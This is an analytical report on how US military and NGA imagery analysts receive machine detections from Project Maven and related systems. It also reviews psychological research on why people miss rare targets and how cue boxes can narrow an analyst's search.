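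RAND judged in 2012 that automatic target recognition was not ready to replace analysts, and that nobody yet fully understood how fast and accurate it needed to be. Cordova and colleagues advised the military to concentrate on particular targets and surroundings, and to test all such systems on footage whose contents were already known.

### Taught on stills, assigned to video

The Air Force also trained its video analysts mainly to work with still images. Hollock counted 44 weeks of training before an analyst could work on video alone. Only the last four to six weeks dealt specifically with video, and nearly all of that took place on the operations floor during real missions. Video analysts then had to requalify on stills every 18 months, although they rarely worked with them.

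Promotion exams had the same bias. One sergeant had spent his early career on drone video and was deployed overseas when his exam approached. After each shift he sat with visiting NGA analysts to learn enough about satellite images to pass.

The difference between the two jobs was already known. NIMA, as NGA was called until 2003, had reported in a briefing that specialists from nearly 20 organisations found that video exploitation had different needs from still imagery. Hollock wanted the Air Force to create a separate video specialty, which would have shortened training and so made it easier to replace people who left. Her evidence came largely from interviews with four imagery specialists, who had doubts. One, who led a video unit, feared that analysts who did only video would lose the research skills needed for stills. Another asked what video-only analysts would do in a war against an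 enemy strong enough to keep drones out of its airspace.

### Project Maven's first task

By 2017 the Pentagon had given up on hiring enough analysts to keep up with the imagery. Shanahan said in a conference speech that year that adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). He led a new team that Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work had established in a 26 April memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017).

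Work wanted the Pentagon to use machine learning much more widely, but he first asked the team only to help exploit video from tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State. The first software would detect objects, classify them and send alerts. The team would add it to existing military systems in 90-day rounds, and would move on to other kinds of intelligence only if this succeeded.

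Colonel Drew Cukor, the team's chief, said the immediate focus was 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Analysts and engineers first had to clean and label footage to train the software. Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

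Doubling an analyst's output would cut the 39 people in the earlier example to about 20, and tripling it would cut them to 13. That would have greatly helped crews watching ordinary drone cameras, but it would not have solved the problem James described, since a third of 117,000 is still 39,000. To handle thousands of views, the software would have to select which ones a person saw. Maven also did not quickly free analysts for deeper work. Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis*, found that Air Force analysts were still often busy with routine tasks.

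### The same pressure from satellites

Satellites now produce images faster than analysts can examine them. NGA's director told Congress in April 2026 that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*). Tripling in six years means growth of about 20% a year. If the number of analysts and their methods stayed the same, each image would get a third of the attention it gets now.

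Commercial and government satellites are both adding to the total. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, is building a fleet of many smaller ones. Jamison (2026) reported in *NRO Sends Third 2026 Architecture Mission Into Orbit With NROL-179 Launch* that the June 2026 launch was the fourteenth for this fleet and the third that year. The government does not publish how many images these satellites take. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, Bredenkamp's predecessor, told AFCEA, a military communications association, only that the increase in terabytes from space would be "substantial over the next decade".

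Analysts can look at a satellite image after it is taken, so nobody has to watch every camera as they would with live video. But analysts may open an image too late for it to be useful, or never open it at all. Bredenkamp said NGA's analysts use computer vision, including Maven's, to sort images quickly, but the software has limits of its own. Whitworth said NGA was processing images 80% faster than a year earlier, according to Defense Daily's *NGA's Latency For Imagery Improves But More Data Requires More Compute*. He warned that the growing number of satellites could erode this gain unless the agency bought more computing power.

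## How do machine detections reach analysts today?

American imagery analysts receive machine detections through three main programs. NGA Maven runs detectors on satellite images and video. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, shows detections on a map with other military data. ASPEN (Analytic Services Production Environment) is NGA's program to modernise how its own analysts work through imagery. Officials have described parts of the process in speeches, testimony to Congress and a public demonstration, but outsiders have to infer the rest.

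Both Mavens grew out of Project Maven. In June 2025, Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that NGA ran the Maven that analyses imagery and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) ran the one that shares data. NGA also had some duties on the Maven Smart System. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered NGA to hand the system's administration and oversight to the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November, Newsroom America reports.

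ASPEN began in May 2023 as a five-year effort to help analysts cope with the growing volume of data. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, Whitworth, then NGA's director, described it as an imagery workflow system "only partially based on AI". NGA has published ASPEN's aims but little about what analysts see when they use it.

### From satellite to report

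The process starts with people deciding where to point the satellites. Brett Markham, NGA's deputy director, told Congress about a centre at the agency's headquarters where staff and military partners sit together, weigh competing requests and plan what to photograph (*Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*, 2026). They can't photograph everything. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that Markham told a conference in May that some people think NGA can see everything all the time, and added, "I wish that were true."

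In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Whitworth explained that NGA labels objects in existing data, builds a model from the labels, and then runs new data through the model to get detections. NGA has different models for different situations, so it must have some way to match each image to the right ones. It presumably does this by region and type of sensor, but this is an inference. The software also has to work out where on Earth each object is, because a commander can do little with a detection that has no coordinates.

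Most of how NGA filters the detections also has to be inferred. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said the agency got "millions of detects" a day and used AI to help sift them, but he did not give the rules. Looking at two million detections for ten seconds each would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly 700 eight-hour shifts, so people probably don't look at them all. The obvious way to reduce the number is to filter by place, type of object and confidence score. If NGA does this, analysts may never see a correct detection of an aircraft at a low-priority airfield.

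The detections that remain go to a queue or a map. How NGA orders its queues is not public. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, demonstrated the Maven Smart System's map in March 2026. Users can turn different types of data on and off. Stanley described the next step as "left click, right click, left click. Magically, it becomes a detection", which then moves into a workflow for choosing how to strike it. DefenseScoop's account leaves unclear whether the user is checking a box that a detector has drawn or entering an object that they found themselves. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the demonstration video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and did not show everything the system does.

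Officials have said less about how analysts review a detection. Whitworth told Defense One that analysts always look for corroboration before they brief a commander or the President on a potential threat. Judging from ordinary practice, an analyst probably opens the full image, compares it with earlier ones, and then confirms, corrects or rejects the machine's label.

NGA also wants to use analysts' findings to train its models. Analysts record what they see in a standard format called structured observations, and NGA is trying to get better at converting these into training labels. They "don't come cheaply", Whitworth said, according to Via Satellite's *NGA Embraces AI to Help Manage Increase in Data*. If analysts open only the images that produce alerts, their corrections will give a model examples of its false alarms but not of the targets it missed.

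The last step is the report, and some reports now reach readers without an analyst. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA puts a template reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around products that no person has handled. Breaking Defense reported that the template includes a matrix showing whether a machine exploited the image or only distributed the product. Readers need to know which, because automatic distribution may only mean that an analyst's report went out faster. Whitworth thought a person might still need to double-check the machine's work in targeting, warning and navigation safety.

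### Live video

Officials have described less of the process for live video. According to Whitworth, a system called MAPSTER gathers still images and video from drones in one place, where users can download them for further exploitation. Another system, GAMBLER, lets troops in the field train detectors for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. It sends detections to handheld devices connected to tactical radios, whose users range from a brigade commander to members of a platoon. Whitworth did not say whether an analyst reviews these detections first or whether that is left to the soldier holding the device.

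People still watch live video around the clock, though each analyst may now watch more feeds or search them differently. In 2026, NGA advertised on USAJOBS, the US government's recruitment site, for full-motion video analysts to work rotating shifts covering 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Stanley said the early aim of Maven was to use AI to "tip and cue" so that people did not have to stare at a screen for 16 hours a day.

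Software probably marks objects on the drone's video feed and tracks them from frame to frame, and the analyst probably then checks a mark and reports the object over chat. This sequence is inferred. If an analyst takes ten seconds to decide whether the mark on a car is right, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 140 metres in that time.

### Looking for change

In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), former NGA director for analysis Shelby Pierson names two proven uses of computer vision in intelligence: detecting change and monitoring objects over time.

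Change detection compares a new image with a baseline, a record of what a place normally looks like. The software can compare the images directly, which may reveal a new trench or building that it has no label for, but snow and moving shadows also show up as changes. Comparing lists of detected objects instead avoids most of the trouble with snow, but it finds changes only in objects the software has labels for.

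Comparing counts also requires a rule for how large a change must be before the software alerts an analyst. At an airfield with 20 large aircraft, Planet's detector would draw about 18 boxes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 2.4 if its errors are random. Suppose the software sends an alert when the count is more than two standard deviations above average, or at least 23 boxes. If four more aircraft arrive, the average rises only to 21, and the chance of an alert on any given day is roughly 30%.

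Averaging the counts over four days halves the random variation. The same rule would then catch the four aircraft about 70% of the time, but the warning would come days later. The limit of 23 would also produce an alert on about 3% of days when nothing had changed, or around 30 false alerts a day across 1,000 airfields.

In 2025 Maven mainly detected specific objects. Whitworth told Defense One that Maven's next stage could find anomalies, such as a truck in an unexpected place or a weapons factory that was unusually busy or quiet. NGA is also still looking for change-detection software for its maps. In July 2026 it asked companies for AI that could detect changes worldwide, according to *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (Vance, 2026).

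### Following an object and sending another sensor

Linking detections of the same object over time is harder with satellites than with video, because hours may pass between images. If one satellite detects a ship travelling at 15 knots and the next image is taken two hours later, the ship could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles of its first position, an area of about 9,700 square kilometres. After six hours the area is nine times as large. Knowing the ship's heading narrows the search, but only if the ship has not turned.

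For this reason, it helps to use a detection to quickly direct another sensor to the same place, which the military calls tipping and cueing. The detection supplies a place, a time and a type of object. A collection manager can then pick a satellite or drone that can soon see the place, perhaps one with a sharper camera or a radar that works through cloud. A detector then processes the new image, and an analyst can compare the results. Pierson gives the example of a container ship that an automated system monitored continuously after signs of suspicious activity.

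NGA confirms that its software sends tip-offs to analysts, collection managers and other systems. Whitworth says in *FY26 VADM Whitworth Testimony HASC National Security Space Programs* that the agency also uses AI-generated data to plan what to collect. NGA plans a service that will continuously offer options to collection managers, which implies that people will still choose. These descriptions don't make clear whether software can already redirect a satellite without anyone's approval.

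Tipping and cueing can also make a detector's miss more serious. Satellites spend more time on places where the detector has found something, so a launcher it misses is less likely to get a second look.

### Users, detections and images

Most of the public figures come from officials responsible for the programs.

Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* gives the only figure for imagery reviewed, which dates from September 2024 or earlier. Neither Markham nor Bredenkamp updated it in their 2026 testimony. Harper (2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, on the Maven Smart System in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

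| Speaker | Date | Program | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitworth, in Defense Daily | By September 2024 | NGA Maven | Analysts sorted through 40% more imagery than in the previous year |
| Whitworth | May 2025 | NGA Maven | 20,000 active users; millions of detections a day |
| Markham | March 2026 | NGA Maven | Over 30,000 active users; "millions of detections", over an unstated period |
| Mazol, in Harper | September 2026 | Maven Smart System | Over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January |

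Few of the Maven Smart System's 100,000 users are likely to be imagery analysts. Every combatant command uses the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and it also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Mazol linked the system's growth to the war with Iran. Stanley said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, but he did not say how many of those targets a detector had found first.

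The 40% increase in imagery relates more closely to analysts' work, but it measures volume, not quality. If analysts worked the same number of hours, they had about 29% less time per image. The shorter time is fine if the software let them skip empty images, but worrying if they rushed through the rest.

Officials have also used the figure of 80% to describe different things. Whitworth said in his 2025 speech that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80% in a year. Markham told Congress that combatant commands reported finding objects of interest up to 80% faster "in some cases". Neither figure measures the total time from taking a picture to finishing a report. Suppose an image takes two hours to reach the ground, ten minutes to go through the detector and an hour to review. Cutting the detector's time by 80% would save eight minutes out of 190, about 4%.

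Whitworth said a 20-person targeting team at Fort Bragg, using both Mavens, had matched or exceeded the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. The comparison is hard to interpret without knowing whether the 20 had the same duties, or how many people elsewhere prepared the data they used.

### Is machine detection already routine?

NGA's leaders describe detectors as part of everyday work, as Bredenkamp did in testimony to Congress in April 2026. But Pierson, in an essay based on information up to January 2026, writes that analysts still scan images, identify objects and assess changes by hand, and warns against leaving computer vision confined to pilot projects, demonstrations and a few narrow missions.

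Both accounts could be accurate, since an analyst can use Maven every day and still do most of the searching by eye. Markham estimated that automated tools do about 30% of basic analytic work. The agency's leaders also accept that there is more to do, and in May 2026 Bredenkamp was still finalising a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Pierson knows the agency from the inside but offers no survey or workload data. Neither Pierson nor the officials give the share of images that analysts open because of a machine's alert, which would be the most useful figure.

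Pierson blames institutions more than technology. One problem is that developers often can't see the classified images they need to retrain a model when an enemy changes its equipment or camouflage. They also need images without targets, so that the model learns what to ignore. The relevant images are scattered across organisations and classification levels.

Analysts also answer personally for judgments that may lead to military action, but they have little guidance on how to use a detector's confidence score. An analyst who relies on a wrong detection has to explain the mistake, so it is safer to search the image again by hand. Professional culture adds to this caution because analysts build their reputations on their own judgment, and Pierson thinks many worry about what their value will be if machines see everything first. The essay also criticises purchasing rules that freeze a model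 once it is approved, and the lack of a single official in charge.

In an essay, Pierson calls for machine-first search to become the default, with analysts scanning by hand only when they can justify it. One of the main examples is Israel, where Pierson, citing public reporting, writes that automated detection directed analysts to movement near known sites and changes at suspected ones, while people concentrated on validating detections, putting them in context and making decisions. But Pierson doesn't say how long the reviewers spent on each alert or how often they rejected one. The essay has even less on human review in Ukraine or in China, where Pierson describes automated tracking of ships in the South China Sea.

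Pierson acknowledges several good reasons for analysts to be cautious. A detector may fail on equipment that was not in its training images, and an enemy may try to deceive it. Knowing that an object is a tank is often enough for general analysis, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, which needs detailed labels that soon go out of date. Pierson also writes that models sometimes outperform people working alone, but gives no test results. An NGA official worries that employees' skills will atrophy if they depend on AI, according to Defense One's *Want to join NGA?* (2026).

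NGA could estimate how many targets machine-first search would miss by having analysts search a random sample of the images that produced no alerts, but the sample would have to be large. If analysts searched 1,000 of these images and found nothing, the true share containing a target could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 images in every 100,000, at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that analysts would still notice a target after looking at hundreds of images without one.

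## Why do people miss rare targets?

An audit of images that produced no alerts depends on how well the analysts spot targets. If they overlook 30% of targets, finding none in 1,000 images means the true share of such images that contain a target could be as high as 0.43%, instead of 0.3%.

People miss rare targets for two separate reasons. In the vigilance decrement, they detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch. In the low-prevalence effect, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and this can happen even when they are still fresh. Nearly all the evidence on both effects comes from laboratory volunteers and professions other than imagery analysis.

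### Long watches

In 1943 the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review. His Clock Test imitated a radar display with a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps. Observers had to report when the pointer occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that in later experiments the decline sometimes began within five minutes, depending on the task.

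Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets, and *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes the two main kinds of theory. Overload theories hold that watching drains a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. Accuracy does fall faster when the task also makes people hold positions in memory, which supports this view. Underload theories hold that watching demands so little that people respond automatically and their minds drift. The answer matters in practice, because an overloaded analyst needs less to do and an underloaded one may need more. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the question as open after more than 75 years of research.

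Research cited by Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* suggests that the decline may not happen when professionals read mammograms in a clinic, perhaps because they care about finding cancers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that mammograms also stay on the screen until the reader has finished, while the signals in vigilance experiments are brief. Searching satellite images is therefore closer to mammography, while watching live drone video is closer to Mackworth's task. The Air Force's video shifts of eight to 12 hours were also at least four times as long as his sessions.

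### Two thresholds

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for targets in pictures that imitated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of them did.

Some of these misses are mistaken key presses. People who have pressed "absent" many times in a row may press it again before they register what they have seen, and they catch many of these errors if they can correct their last answer. But Michael Van Wert and colleagues reported in 2009 that people often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves.

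Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that as targets became rarer, people demanded more evidence before calling an object a target and gave up sooner on pictures in which they had found nothing. Their sensitivity stayed the same. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that searchers use one threshold to judge each object, such as whether a dark oblong is a missile launcher or a shipping container, and another to decide when to stop looking.

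An analyst can miss a launcher by looking at it but demanding too much evidence, or by ending the search before looking at it. Eye tracking can distinguish these errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an earlier experiment at 10% prevalence in which searchers had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. Telling those searchers to accept weaker evidence would have prevented at most a quarter of their misses.

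Demanding more evidence for rare things is reasonable. In signal detection theory, a searcher who wants to make as few errors as possible should set the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] ÷ d'

where p is the prevalence. The lenient searcher described earlier, with a d' of 2.56 and a criterion of 0, has the best setting for 50% prevalence. At 1% prevalence the best criterion is about 1.8. Among 10,000 places with 100 targets, it produces 70 misses and about ten false alarms, compared with the lenient searcher's ten misses and 990 false alarms. The stricter criterion leads to far fewer errors but misses most of the targets. The formula treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the best criterion at 1% prevalence would be 0 again.

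### How large is the shift?

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 effects from 29 publications that compared search at medium prevalence (40–60%) with search at low prevalence (usually 2–5%). When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), where the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If their criteria follow a bell curve, the average searcher at low prevalence was stricter than about 96% of searchers at medium prevalence. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

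The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had usable data. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely explanation for the gap between small and big studies. The direction of the shift is hard to doubt, since they expect almost any new study to find a shift in the same direction.

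The shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger when experimenters told people after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect no target. Feedback at the end of each block of pictures had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

Imagery analysts probably seldom learn whether an image they called empty really was, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how often they miss rare targets. In one study that Caruso and colleagues describe, novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups became less willing to call a cell cancerous when such cells were rare and they received feedback, but neither group changed significantly without feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people make the opposite error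 and include more things in a category as its members become rare. An analyst who did this would start to mistake ordinary lorries for launchers, but researchers have not reliably found this error in visual search.

Expertise made no detectable difference in the meta-analysis, which is a reason to doubt that imagery analysts are immune. However, the experts were radiologists and airport security officers, so imagery analysts themselves were not measured.

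### Wandering minds

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed data from 60 online volunteers who each looked for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the volunteers said whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

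Volunteers missed more Ts when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers took wandering into account, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target. But in one analysis, prevalence still had a direct effect, and their best model was only slightly better than some of the others. They concluded that rare targets cause misses partly by making minds wander and partly in some more direct way.

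Both accounts can be true, since an analyst's mind could easily wander on some images and the analyst could give up too early on others. But mind wandering is unlikely to be the full explanation. It increased both false alarms and misses, which means lower sensitivity, but Caruso and colleagues found no consistent change in sensitivity. Mind wandering also made people slower to answer "absent", whereas rarity usually makes them faster.

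Finding a T may also have influenced the self-reports, because someone who has just found one has a good reason to say they were concentrating. This might explain why the low-prevalence group reported more mind-wandering on displays with a T, but not clearly more on displays without one. If long runs of empty displays were boring people, the difference should have appeared on those displays too.

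### Moving displays

A person watching live video doesn't decide when to stop searching one picture and move on to the next, so stopping too soon should cause fewer misses. Becker and colleagues tested this with 193 online volunteers. Some searched still displays of 24 letters. Others watched letters drift across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they saw the target. Each letter took about six seconds to cross. In each group, the target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods.

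Volunteers found 51.6% of targets in the still displays and 40.2% in the moving ones. Rarity reduced detection by about five percentage points in both. Volunteers found only 37.3% of rare moving targets. The difference between still and moving displays is hard to interpret, because people searching still displays also raised far more false alarms (18.7% against 1.6%) and may simply have been readier to say "target".

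Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity affects a search before the person examines anything closely. On this view, the visual system roughly scores each object on how much it stands out and resembles the target, and the person closely examines only high-scoring objects. When targets are rare, an object needs a higher score to be examined. This effect would apply to video as well as stills.

The volunteers found most of the moving targets near the upper centre of the screen, which suggests that they kept their eyes there and waited for letters to drift past. An analyst watching a wide-area picture of a city might do the same and neglect the edges. But real video contains far more cues than drifting letters do, since vehicles follow roads and a car that stops in an odd place attracts attention.

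### Remedies

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods in 2007, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Forcing people to wait before answering did not solve the problem. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not solve it either. Studies disagree on whether a second searcher helps.

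Experimenters eliminated the effect by asking people to pick whichever object looked most like the target, so nobody could answer "absent". But this method produces a false alarm in every empty picture, and when other researchers then asked whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect came back.

Probe trials are more practical. The experimenter slips pictures with known targets into the work and usually tells the searcher afterwards where the target was. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried this with undergraduates looking for letters. The table compares two of their experiments with five by Kunar and colleagues, who tested people with no medical training at a target prevalence of 4%. Kunar and colleagues' effects are in standard deviations, and an effect of around 0.8 counts as large.

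| Remedy | Task | Effect on detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trials with feedback | Letters | Hits rose from 68.0% to 75.6% | No reliable change |
| Probe trials, half the people with feedback | Letters | Hits rose from 68.7% to 74.4% | No reliable change |
| Falsely telling people they miss too many | Mammograms | Misses fell by 1.63 | Rose by 1.29 |
| Falsely telling people they make too many errors of both kinds | Mammograms | No reliable change | Rose by 1.03 |
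| Signing a pledge to search carefully | Letters | Misses fell by 0.79 | No reliable change |
| Signing the same pledge | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Reading about the medical importance of the task | Mammograms | Misses fell by 0.87 | No reliable change |

Probe trials improved detection by six to eight percentage points, but when volunteers searched for both T and O and every probe contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that this was because probes drew people's eyes towards objects that resembled the probe and did not make them look at more objects overall. Probes showing a familiar tank might therefore help an analyst find more of those tanks without helping them find a new type of launcher. Probes also take time, since they made up a quarter of the displays in these two experiments.

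Probes may not work better than simpler precautions either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that probes did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case. Airports already use probes, inserting artificial threats into baggage X-rays, mainly to train and monitor staff.

False feedback mostly shifted the searchers' criterion, so they caught more cancers by calling more things cancer. It also requires deceiving the searchers, which would be hard to sustain with analysts whose job is checking evidence. Stressing the task's importance looks better, but Kunar and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5. Professional analysts presumably already know their work matters. Money can help too, though *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence influenced searchers more than rewards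 did.

Rest and rotation address the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers kept up their early performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. This schedule would double the number of people needed for each screen unless they did other work in between. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports that occasional feedback also helps, though how much depends on the person's cognitive ability. A rested analyst still has to search for rare targets. Breaks might reduce the low-prevalence effect if mind wandering causes much of it, but Dewis and colleagues did not test breaks.

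Machine cues are another possible remedy, with side effects of their own.

### From volunteers to imagery cells

Imagery analysts probably also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because this low-prevalence effect appears with letters, X-rays and medical images, and among professionals as well as students. The size of the effect is probably different for analysts, because they work under different conditions. A student looking for a T for course credit has little reason to care and no other information, while an analyst knows the airfield, has last week's picture, and may have a report that something is due to arrive.

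Military targets can also be far rarer than the 10% in many of these experiments. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may have been less familiar with the rarest items because they had seen so few of them, but analysts can study reference pictures of equipment they have never found.

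Nobody can safely extend the laboratory results to such low levels, because few experiments have tested prevalence below 1%. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point by which prevalence fell. If that rate held at every level, going from 1% to 0.01% would hardly matter, because the difference is less than one percentage point. In the luggage game, detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency reduced detection by about the same amount. The two patterns lead to very different predictions for imagery.

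Telling analysts how common targets are may not be enough to correct their expectations. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) had 48 students remove explosive cylinders from a virtual burning building. Students who had trained with many explosives, and were then correctly told there would be fewer, still removed more harmless cylinders than students whose conditions had stayed the same. Analysts who train on pictures full of equipment might likewise report too much when they start real work.

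A detector also changes prevalence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 places contain an aircraft, and the software has the recall and precision that Planet published. It marks about 90 places, 87% of them correctly, and misses 22 aircraft among the other 910. Prevalence was 10% before the software ran. It is now 87% for an analyst checking the marked places and 2.4% for one searching the rest.

An agency could measure how well that colleague searches by hiding known targets among the unmarked images. It could then use the share that analysts found to work out how far to raise the audit's upper limit. The hidden targets would have to resemble the ones the detector misses. Adding them would also make targets more common than usual, so analysts would probably find a somewhat smaller share on an ordinary day.

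## What do boxes on the screen do to an analyst's search?

A box around a real target can draw an analyst's attention to a place they would have skipped, which should prevent some of the misses that come from ending a search too early. But the analyst also spends time on incorrect boxes, and may neglect the rest of the image, including targets the detector failed to mark. Psychologists use the term "attentional tunneling" for concentrating so much on a cued place that one fails to notice other things in view.

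### How much time a box saves

Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, uses a simple model to predict search times. A person checks objects one at a time and stops on finding the target, which happens on average halfway through:

search time = a + tN/2

N is the number of objects, t is the time to check one, and a is the time to respond. With no target present, the person has to check every object, which takes a + tN. With a cue that is always right, the person checks only one object, which takes a + t.

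Suppose an image shows 48 vehicles, one of them a missile launcher, and an analyst needs half a second to check each vehicle and one second to respond. Finding the launcher takes 13 seconds on average without a box and 1.5 seconds with a correct one. A wrong box adds only half a second, because the analyst dismisses it and searches as before. If the box is right with probability r, the average time is

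a + t + (1 − r)tN/2

or 3.9 seconds when r is 80%. In this model a box saves time if it is right more often than 2/N, which here is about 4%.

The saving depends on having exactly one target. If there is no launcher, or if there might be a second one, a thorough analyst still checks all 48 vehicles, which takes 25 seconds with or without a detector. Most places that analysts search contain no target. In those places, boxes save much time only if the analyst stops checking unmarked objects, and then the analyst misses whatever the detector missed.

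Wrong cues do more harm in video, where the analyst may not get a second chance to look. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards*, showed 100 online volunteers short dashboard-camera clips. Each clip ended one second after a hazard began, and the volunteers had to press a key to show whether it was on the left or the right. In some clips a red ring flashed for a sixth of a second, half the time around the hazard and otherwise around a harmless object on the other side. Correct rings made people respond faster, and wrong rings made them miss more hazards.

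### Cued tanks and an uncued nuclear device

The best-known evidence of tunneling comes from an experiment for the US Army. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) asked 16 people, eight of them from the Army, to act as scouts. Each sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on three walls and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. They wore glasses that imitated a helmet display by adding green symbols to the view. While searching, they also had to watch a bar on this display and press a button whenever it reached a mark.

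An arrow on the display always pointed towards the tanks and half of the mines, and changed into an aiming mark when the target came into view. The soldiers and the other mines had no cue, and the arrows never pointed to a false target.

In two of every 20 searches, the experimenters added a nuclear device within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device never had a cue, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets did. The scouts could make only one report in each search and had instructions to report the device over anything else.

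The scouts found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, with no reliable difference in accuracy. But they found only 72% of the nuclear devices near an uncued soldier, and 53% of those near a cued tank. Army personnel and civilians showed the same pattern.

The 28% miss rate shows that people miss rare targets even without a cue to distract them. The cue appears to have added another 19 percentage points, but the tanks themselves may have caused some of this increase. Yeh and colleagues never showed a tank without an arrow, so they could not rule out that tanks attract more attention than soldiers.

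### Tunneling or stopping early?

Another weakness of the nuclear device experiment is that the first report ended the search. The arrow led scouts to the tank quickly, leaving them less time to come across the device. Scouts who reported a device near a tank did so slightly faster than others reported cued tanks, as one would expect if scouts reported whichever object they saw first.

Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for ending a search because one target has been found. It can happen without any machine, for example when an analyst finds a launcher, writes it up and moves to the next image without noticing the command vehicle behind the trees. In tunneling, the analyst keeps searching but looks mostly at the place the box marks, or looks at the command vehicle without noticing it. Tunneling can happen even when the box is wrong and the analyst has found nothing.

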